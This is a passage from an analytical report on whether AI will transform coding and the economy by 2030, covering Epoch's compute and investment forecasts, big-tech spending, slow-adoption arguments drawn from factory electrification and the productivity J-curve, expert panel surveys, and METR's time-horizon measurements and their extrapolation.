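Epoch's best-known estimate is that AI assistants will make researchers at least 10–20% more productive at desk work. It is based on trials, beginning in late 2023, of Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. Six of the seven studies Epoch considered found gains of 20–70%. The seventh, whose method Epoch thought was arguably the most thorough, found that AI slowed programmers down by about 20%. Epoch is therefore using the effect of an early coding assistant on programmers to predict the effect of AI on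 mathematicians and biologists in 2030. Epoch thinks the real effect could be larger, but it would still apply only to part of their work, since biologists, for example, also have to wait for cells to grow.

This is one reason Epoch warns that AI's effects may come well after its abilities. A new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval, so most drugs that regulators approve in 2030 were in trials by 2025. Software should change much sooner, because programmers can test a result within minutes and mistakes rarely endanger anyone. Bengio and colleagues write that coding assistants became common among developers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match doctors in research often need another three to five years for approval, installation and training.

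Epoch nevertheless expects AI to be at least as important as the internet by 2030. Whether it could also serve as infrastructure depends partly on whether there are enough chips to meet demand, the problem raised by Frischmann's first condition. Epoch roughly estimates that the world's three billion or so workers work a third of the time and could do about a quarter of their tasks remotely, so about 250 million people are doing such tasks at any moment. If each needs the equivalent of one H100 chip, half of the 600 million that Epoch projects would be just enough, but not if each worker ran several agents at once.

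### Whether more compute will keep improving models

The most common objection to Epoch's forecast is that scaling is "hitting a wall", a phrase that covers several different claims. One is that the scaling laws have broken down. These laws are observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text, and they have held while models grew about a millionfold. Epoch found little public evidence that they were failing, though neither report treats them as a guarantee.

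A subtler claim is that models still predict text better as they grow but no longer become much more useful. Epoch disputes this partly by citing GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model from early 2025 that scored about 20% higher than its predecessor GPT-4o on GPQA, roughly what the trend implied. But OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its gains matched the scaling laws, which Bengio and colleagues take as a sign that a better score may not be worth what it costs. GPT-5 then outperformed it, probably with less training compute. The rapid rise in time horizons since then is good evidence that progress has not stalled in general, but weaker evidence that larger training runs caused the improvement.

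Data could run short before compute does. Epoch estimates that people have published between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, and that developers could use it all up before 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. Epoch argues that they can also train on images, audio and video, or on material that models write themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek is thought to have trained its R1 model to reason by starting with tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and letting the model generate trillions of tokens of attempted solutions.

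This works for mathematics and code because, as in Patel's argument about AI research, models can check their answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that when answers are hard to check, as in strategic planning, errors could build up from one generation of models to the next. A shortage of human text is therefore a much smaller problem for coding than for work that depends on judgement.

Developers could also find better training methods and buy fewer chips. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that methods have been improving efficiency two- to sixfold a year, yet companies have kept buying more hardware. Epoch expects them to continue, because a better method gets more out of every chip. Epoch also saw no particular reason for progress in methods to accelerate, but METR's findings at Anthropic now provide one. Faster progress might make Epoch's forecasts of chips and power wrong, but the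 abilities it predicts would arrive sooner.

Companies might instead use their chips to run models for customers, leaving too few for training. Epoch thinks this is unlikely because training a model more can reduce the compute needed to run it. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it. The evidence so far suggests that with ten times as much training, the model could produce equally good answers with about a tenth of the running compute. The company would then need about 20 units in total instead of 101. Epoch found that running models took 60–80% of the compute in the cases it examined, while Bengio and colleagues say that research and development takes the bulk of AI companies' spending on compute. Neither account suggests that running models for customers has left too little compute for training.

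### Power and chips

The world as a whole can probably supply enough electricity. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite a projection by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That would be about 3.6% of the world demand that Epoch assumes for 2030. Epoch's main estimate is that AI will use 1.2% of the world's electricity, or roughly 320 terawatt-hours, well within the IEA's total. In an Epoch example where AI's power use doubles every year, it reaches 640 terawatt-hours, two-thirds of what the IEA expects all data centres to use.

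Delivering 10 gigawatts to a single training run is harder, because hardly any power station produces that much. Epoch suggests that developers spread the run over several sites, as Google has already done with one of its Gemini models, and build solar farms with batteries or gas plants that don't need a grid connection. It thinks power is unlikely to hold back training before 2028 and that developers can solve the problem after that.

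Construction plans for 2026 partly support this. Oracle, which rents computing capacity to AI companies, plans to add 7 gigawatts over the next few years and have more than 10 by the end of its 2028 financial year, according to the Taiwanese news report *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (聯合新聞網, 2026). But the training run that Epoch projects for 2030 would need about as much power as all of Oracle's data centres combined.

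There should also be enough chips, though one company would need a large share of them. Training runs now last about two months. A developer would need about 2 × 10^22 operations a second to perform 10^29 in that time, or 7% of the capacity that Epoch expects all Nvidia chips to have in 2030. Chips rarely work at full speed, and at a third of their peak the run would need about a fifth of that capacity. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single company owns 10–40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. A company would need a share well above the bottom of that range to manage such a run.

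Suppliers that fall behind can't catch up quickly. Wang and Chen list memory, chip packaging and power connections among the inputs that are hard to expand at short notice, and Bengio and colleagues say a chip factory takes three to five years to build. A factory begun at the end of 2026 would open in late 2029 at the earliest, too late to do much for a training run in 2030. Late deliveries have already reduced spending at Microsoft, which invested $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the expected $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late.

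### Who pays for it

Epoch accepted that investors might decide scaling was too expensive, but saw little sign of it in 2025, and spending has grown much larger since. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is more than three times the cost of Epoch's $200 billion cluster, although it also covers ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses. In the third quarter the four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier, close to the 90% annual growth in the cost of the largest AI clusters.

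Their income has not kept up. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports that in the first nine months of 2026 they spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, nearly all of the $498 billion they took in from their operations. A year earlier, they spent $257.4 billion out of $401.7 billion. Spending rose by 93%, while cash from operations rose by 24%. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares.

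The table lists the plans Fitzgerald collected and each company's free cash flow, which is the cash left from its operations after capital spending. The cash flow figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a *Financial Times* report.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
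| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The companies are borrowing to make up the difference. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four, together with Oracle, sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would have available. The companies remain very profitable and can afford this for a while, but they now depend on lenders and shareholders in a way they did not when Epoch wrote. After the third-quarter results, investors cut the four companies' combined market value by nearly $900 billion.

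OpenAI depends much more on outside money. In February 2026 it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier spoken of $1.4 trillion in commitments. The Decoder published three successive forecasts by OpenAI of the company's yearly cash flow, which The Information had obtained.

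| Year | Forecast in early 2025 | Forecast in third quarter of 2025 | Forecast in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −$8 billion | −$17 billion | −$25 billion |
| 2027 | −$20 billion | −$35 billion | −$57 billion |
| 2028 | −$11 billion | −$47 billion | −$85 billion |
| 2029 | +$12 billion | −$8 billion | −$51 billion |
| 2030 | +$41 billion | +$38 billion | +$39 billion |

In the first forecast, OpenAI would use up $39 billion from 2026 before it began to make money. That figure rose to $107 billion in the second forecast and $218 billion in the third, a more than fivefold increase within about a year, but the cash OpenAI expects to generate in 2030 hardly changed. The bank HSBC was more pessimistic. According to Fortune (2025), its analysts expected in November 2025 that OpenAI would need at least another $207 billion and would still be unprofitable in 2030, even with 44% of the world's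 adults as users.

### Whether revenue can justify the spending

The revenue figures on both sides of this argument are unaudited, and those for 2030 are projections. OpenAI expects more than $280 billion in revenue that year (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). This is in line with Epoch's projection that the leading developers' revenue will reach hundreds of billions of dollars if it keeps growing two- to threefold a year.

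Epoch also asks whether AI could be worth that much to its customers. About 34% of work tasks in the United States can be done remotely. In Epoch's model, GDP would rise by 1–2% if AI doubled output in a tenth of those tasks, and by 6–10% if it doubled output in half of them. As in AI research, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Epoch estimates that even the smaller gain would be worth trillions of dollars, but the model doesn't show how soon it would come.

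Some of the demand has already appeared. Epoch calculated in 2025 that Nvidia's annual revenue would have to reach about $200 billion to justify its share price. Wang and Chen report that Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year alone. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% in the third quarter of 2026 and Microsoft's Azure by 48%.

But Nvidia's strong sales show only that its customers expect to earn back what they spend. Wang and Chen warn of circular demand, in which AI companies' purchases depend on further investment from within the same industry. Meta's plan to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom looks like an example, since all three supply chips. Alphabet's managers have admitted that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet bring in as much advertising money as ordinary search links.

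Falling prices are another difficulty. Epoch estimates that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability drops at least tenfold a year, and sees this as good news because more firms will be able to afford AI. But if suppliers have to pass the savings on, customers could gain trillions while the companies that built the data centres lose money.

The amount the four companies need to recover each year also depends on how long their equipment lasts. If everything they buy in 2026 stays useful for six years on average, they need to recover about $120 billion a year from it, before paying for electricity or staff. If it lasts three years on average, they need to recover about $240 billion a year.

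Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market, such as private AI developers and speculative data-centre projects. They produce no new estimates, but the distinction is useful because investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds. Epoch makes a similar point by comparing AI with the web. Companies invested hundreds of billions of dollars in information technology in 1999, and online sales didn't reach that level until about 2010.

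A delay like that would matter for a forecast about 2030. Epoch thought investors had already committed to the next generation of clusters, which takes the trend to about 2028. After that the evidence is mixed. Alphabet expects to spend considerably more in 2027 and has $924 billion of future purchases under contract, while Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall. If others cut back too, Bengio and colleagues expect further progress to depend more on better methods than on larger training runs. The clusters already built might still be enough for AI to complete coding tasks of several days. A cutback would do more to weaken the claim that whole economies will run on AI, which requires enough computing capacity to serve everyone at once.

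## The view that the economy will take decades to change

AI could do most of what the faster forecasts predict for 2030 and still change most workplaces slowly. With earlier technologies, decades often passed between a working invention and large gains in output, because firms first had to learn how to use it and then reorganise around it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American policy institute, calls people who expect the same of AI "the patient" in a review. They think AI will displace some workers and help others gradually, over several decades or longer. Another group, "the alarmed", expect AI to replace a large portion of office workers in roughly ten years. The two camps disagree about both how fast AI will progress and how much the barriers to adoption matter, so someone can expect very rapid progress and still be patient.

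### The four stages of "normal technology"

The best-known case for slow change is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to change the world a great deal. They think this will take decades because a better model has to pass through several stages before it affects the economy, and there is a limit to how fast each stage can happen.

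The process starts with invention, the development of new methods such as the large language model. Narayanan and Kapoor think invention has limits too, such as the cost of computing and researchers' tendency to work on the same popular ideas. But they say their conclusion would hold even if AI sped up invention without limit, because most benefits and risks come from using AI.

Companies then turn the methods into products. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, gives the example of a code editor with AI built in. Products take longer to develop where mistakes have serious consequences, because they have to improve through use in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades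 because developers could expand each trial only as far as safety allowed. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry, or even in each firm.

Adoption comes next, when people decide to use a product and learn what it is good for. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. But almost a year after it released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

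The last stage is reorganisation, when firms change their structure and the jobs people do, and governments sometimes change the law. This stage is the hardest to predict because many parties may have to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from work where errors harm people. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex system, sold by the health records company Epic, predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the signs it used was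 a prescription for antibiotics, which doctors write when they already suspect sepsis.

They expect people to keep control of AI at work, partly because poorly controlled systems would make too many mistakes to be worth using. But they don't expect a person to approve every action, since that would remove most of the benefit. They prefer audits, live monitoring and automatic stops, with people intervening when something goes wrong. This is close to this report's definition of autonomous operations, so the slow view is compatible with the weak reading of the claim that AI will run operations on its own by 2030.

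This view conflicts more directly with the forecasts on coding. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) compare software development to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI shrinks the middle layer, but they argue that better models alone won't shrink the other two, which then limit the speed of the whole project. They chose software because AI is most capable there and programmers have adopted it exceptionally quickly, so mass layoffs should appear there first if capability alone causes them. The argument is more convincing for delivery, where customers want someone to answer for the result, than for deciding what to build, which models might learn to do well. If a company would rather dismiss its engineers than give up AI, as Kokotajlo forecasts, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

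The wider theory is harder to test, because a prediction that change will take decades is compatible with almost anything that happens by 2030. In response to *AI 2027*, *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that the world in 2027 would be much like 2025, and it declines to describe 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself, so METR's findings at Anthropic are relevant to their view as well as to the view that change will be fast.

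### How electric motors spread through factories

People who hold this view cite electrification as their main historical precedent, as described by the economic historian Paul David (1990). Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. David reports that in 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

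Factories had been built around steam engines and water wheels. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, while belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire factory.

At first, factory owners replaced only the engine. When an engineer visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, he found electric motors in the basement, near the steam engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but everything on the factory floor worked as it had before.

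The larger gains came when manufacturers gave a separate motor to each group of machines, and later to each machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey buildings, since there were no heavy shafts to support. But few owners would tear down a factory that still made money, so many waited until they needed a new one. Some older plants kept turning their shafts with electric motors until the 1960s.

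The table shows how long this took. The motors' share of capacity is the motor capacity listed in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* divided by Devine's totals for all machinery. The figures for output per hour of work are rescaled from Devine's.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 |
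| 1929 | 78% | 220 |

Factory output per hour grew by 28% in the twenty years when electric motors went from supplying almost none of factories' power to supplying half of it, and by 72% in the next ten years. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the acceleration to a new kind of factory, built around electric power, that needed less fixed capital and made workers more productive. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause.

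*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, found that manufacturers who adopted electricity raised their productivity and output relative to those who didn't. It links delays in adoption to power transmission and finance, so the layout of old factories was probably only part of the problem. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good precedent but wants to give other episodes equal weight. Radical new technology did not drive the productivity boom after the Second World War, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early.

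AI is also spreading faster than electricity did. In 1889, seven years after Edison began selling power, electric motors supplied about 0.3% of the power in American factories. ChatGPT won't be seven years old until November 2029, but AI has already spread much further than that. Electrification is therefore a better guide to the order of events (adoption, then reorganisation, then the largest gains) than to how many years they will take.

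### Why productivity can fall before it rises

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a general theory of this delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to train staff, organise its data and redesign how it works. These are investments, much like a new building, but national accounts mostly leave them out. The firm therefore appears to produce less with the same staff, and its measured productivity falls. It rises steeply later, when the investments pay off, which gives the curve its J shape.

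Suppose a firm has 100 employees, who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the firm's work around AI instead, and then they return to their old jobs. The table values the redesign at what those ten people would otherwise have produced.

| Year | Employees on ordinary work | Output of each | Measured output | Uncounted redesign work | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
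| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 1.0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.1 | 99 | 11 | 110 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.2 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

In the first year, an economist who looked only at measured output would conclude that AI had made the firm 10% less productive. In the third year, the same economist would see a 21% jump, although full output rose by only 9%.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the idea to computer hardware and software. They counted the hidden investments and estimated that by the end of 2017 American productivity was about 16% higher than the official figures showed.

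The J-curve weakens the common argument that AI can't be useful because it hasn't shown up in the productivity figures. But it doesn't show that a boom is coming, since the figures would also be flat if AI were useless. A better test is whether firms are redesigning how they work. If most don't start until 2027 or 2028, the economy could still be near the bottom of the curve in 2030, even with excellent models.

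### Why the spread of a technology may matter more than its invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it through the most industries. In his view, such technologies matter more to a country's power than inventing new technologies first and dominating the industries that sell them, which is the common explanation.

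In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding argues that this happened because American firms adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan moved ahead in consumer electronics and some computer chips, but American firms used computers more widely.

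On this account, the race to build the best model is a poor guide to which country's economy will first run on AI. The number of people in ordinary firms who can adapt AI to the work would be a better guide. But Ding relies on only a few cases, and AI may need fewer specialists than machine tools did because people can give it instructions in everyday language. AI companies still seem to think that customers need expert help. According to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

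### Those who doubt that capability will keep pace

Some sceptics expect AI itself to fall short. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks machines also need to learn how the physical world works so they can predict the results of their actions.

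The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike those they were trained on. In September 2026 he disputed the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread on his writing about compute. Recent models improved partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Ord argues that companies can't keep multiplying the compute they use for this training now that it is no longer a small share of the total.

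Ord's forecast will be the easiest to check, since growth in the standard measures should slow within a year or two if he is right. Even if LeCun and Marcus are right about human-level intelligence, AI could still meet the weak reading on coding, which requires much less. Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't depend on any of these arguments, because they expect slow change even if models keep improving quickly. When disappointment with GPT-5 won them new supporters in 2025, they objected that one weak product was no reason to agree with them.

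### What the expert panel expects by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI researchers, economists and other specialists, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In the first rounds, in 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. That would still leave more than four-fifths of work hours without it.

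The panel also considered three scenarios for 2030. Although many of the experts were cautious, on average they gave a 23% chance to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Such AI would be at least as strong as an automated coder. They gave 28% to slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much, which leaves about half for something in between.

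Its dates for AGI are much later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition is demanding, because AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

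*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), published by the institute itself, reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to discount the late dates, and it seriously weakens the panel's forecasts of capability. It matters less for the forecast of work hours, which also depends on how quickly people change their habits. But people will presumably use better models more, so the 18% forecast may be too low as well.

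Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers that appears to show an even longer delay. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time it takes to put AI to use, but this is doubtful because the survey told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The 69-year gap is better evidence that a question's wording can change experts' answers than that adoption will take that long.

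### Whether AI can spread faster than electricity did

The *AI 2027* team replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper argues that the two look at the most cautious organisations, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs months of meetings and an expensive installation to adopt a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also argues that AI fits easily into existing work because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

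Offices can adopt chatbots more easily than factories could adopt electric motors, because most offices already have computers and an internet connection and don't need to alter their buildings. The study of North Carolina also supports the view that AI will change the economy quickly. If a lack of power lines and finance held electricity back, AI has the advantage of a network that already reaches its users. It still needs new data centres, and the companies building them are borrowing heavily.

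The AI Futures Project also questions the claim that AI must learn slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI system that learned as efficiently as people do wouldn't need two decades of data. This is a fair objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's use of self-driving cars as a precedent. But regulators would still want proof that such a system was safe, and serious accidents are so rare that measuring their frequency takes a great many miles of driving.

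The reply is less convincing about reorganisation. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT may make a better decision, but the hospital keeps the same staff, appointments and rules. Similarly, the mill in Taftville installed new motors in the basement but kept the old belts upstairs. Private use can spread quickly because no one else has to change anything, but for the same reason it doesn't lead to a service that AI runs on its own.

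The boldest firms don't always win. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that Waymo, the most careful of the large self-driving companies, became the leader in safety. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Boldness probably works better in ordinary software, where a company can usually reverse a mistake.

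AI can already help with its own installation by writing the code that connects two systems, drafting training material and preparing paperwork for regulators. This should lower the cost of adoption and shorten the J-curve. But someone with authority still has to accept the legal risk, and staff have to explain the unwritten rules of their jobs. The AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, but this assumes a leap in capability that Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. The project also acknowledges that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms need robots or have to refit factories.

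The AI Futures Project can concede this because its forecast depends mostly on three early adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their newest models and face little regulation of that use, so the barriers that slow down hospitals hardly apply to them. If their use of AI is enough to transform AI research, the fast view could be right about coding by 2028 while most hospitals, factories and benefits offices are still in the first years of reorganising.

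## How far the trend in autonomous coding can be extended to 2030

Most forecasts of autonomous coding, including Kokotajlo's and the OECD's, start from METR's time horizons. People who expect fast change extend the trend to 2030, and sceptics doubt that it measures real work. Judging between these views requires knowing something about how METR gets its numbers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

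METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete software tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

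AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR gives each model a set of software tools and runs it about six times on every task. A program marks each attempt pass or fail. The current suite of 228 tasks consists of 66 very short tasks, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and 5 research engineering tasks from RE-Bench.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, according to a logistic formula:

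*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and *β* to the passes and fails. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *β* is 1, the formula simplifies to *h*/(*h* + *t*). A model with a four-hour horizon would then complete 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

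The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work alone. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would (METR, 2026). The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks were in the first group could already hand them over to the model.

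### The readings so far

The table lists some of the leading models. METR calculates the intervals by refitting the curve many times to random draws from its tasks and the models' attempts. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a forecaster who now works at METR.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
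| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | above the range METR considers reliable |

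In March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curves. The old method penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, according to METR (2026). The table's first five rows predate the correction and the last two follow it, so the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was probably a little larger than shown.

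The horizon's doubling time depends on which models and tasks go into the calculation. In January, METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with the current one and recalculated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row doesn't change because METR kept the old results for models from before 2023. In the second row, changing the set of tasks alone shortened the doubling time by a fifth. The estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

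The fastest figure may overstate future progress because its trend starts in 2024, when the best models were improving over an unusually easy range of task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of this easy range in 2024. GPT-4o, from May of that year, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 40 minutes for o1, from December.

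But growth has stayed fast since then. The horizon rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released less than a year later, which is one doubling every 97 days. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was 144 days, well below the long-run average.

### What the trend gives for 2030

Extending the trend takes one line of arithmetic. Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours, and there were about 1,790 days from then to the end of 2030. If the horizon doubles every *T* days, it will reach

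12 hours × 2^(1,790/*T*)

by the end of the decade. The table uses three values of *T*. The first is the four months that Kokotajlo adopted in April, and the second is close to the long-run rate of about seven months. The third, one doubling a year, assumes a sharp slowdown of the kind Ord expects. A work-year is 2,000 hours and a work-month is a twelfth of that.

| Doubling time | Doublings by end of 2030 | Horizon at end of 2030 | Reaches one work-month | Reaches one work-year |
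|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 days | 14.7 | more than 150 work-years | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days | 8.6 | 2.4 work-years | spring 2028 | April 2030 |
| 365 days | 4.9 | 9 work-weeks | November 2029 | June 2033 |

The longest result is almost 900 times the shortest, although the doubling times differ only by a factor of three. The doubling time is in the exponent, so a small error compounds over nearly five years. Lengthening it from 122 days to 132 more than halves the result for 2030. METR's 89-day figure would give about 6,800 work-years. The starting point matters much less. If the true horizon in February was 6 hours, every result for 2030 would halve and every date would be one doubling time later.

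The first row can't be taken literally, because a task of 150 work-years is several times longer than a career and METR could never time a person doing it. Software projects of that size exist, but teams do them by dividing up the work, and METR counts only tasks that people can't easily split into independent parts. It would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The longest task in METR's suite takes less than 30 hours, about a ten-thousandth of what the first row projects. At most, the row shows that if the horizon kept doubling every four months, task length would stop being the main obstacle to autonomous coding well before 2030.

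The dates for shorter tasks are more useful. Even if the horizon doubles only once a year, it passes one work-month before the end of 2029. The weak reading on coding requires only tasks of several days, so it would hold even if progress slowed a lot, at least on the kind of task METR measures. If AI greatly sped up AI research, all these dates would come sooner.

### Why the newest figures are so uncertain

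METR's suite has too few hard tasks for today's models. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described it as "now nearly saturated". To find where a model's success falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR warning that these results are extremely noisy.

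A few tasks can therefore change the result substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is unusually good at making programs run better.

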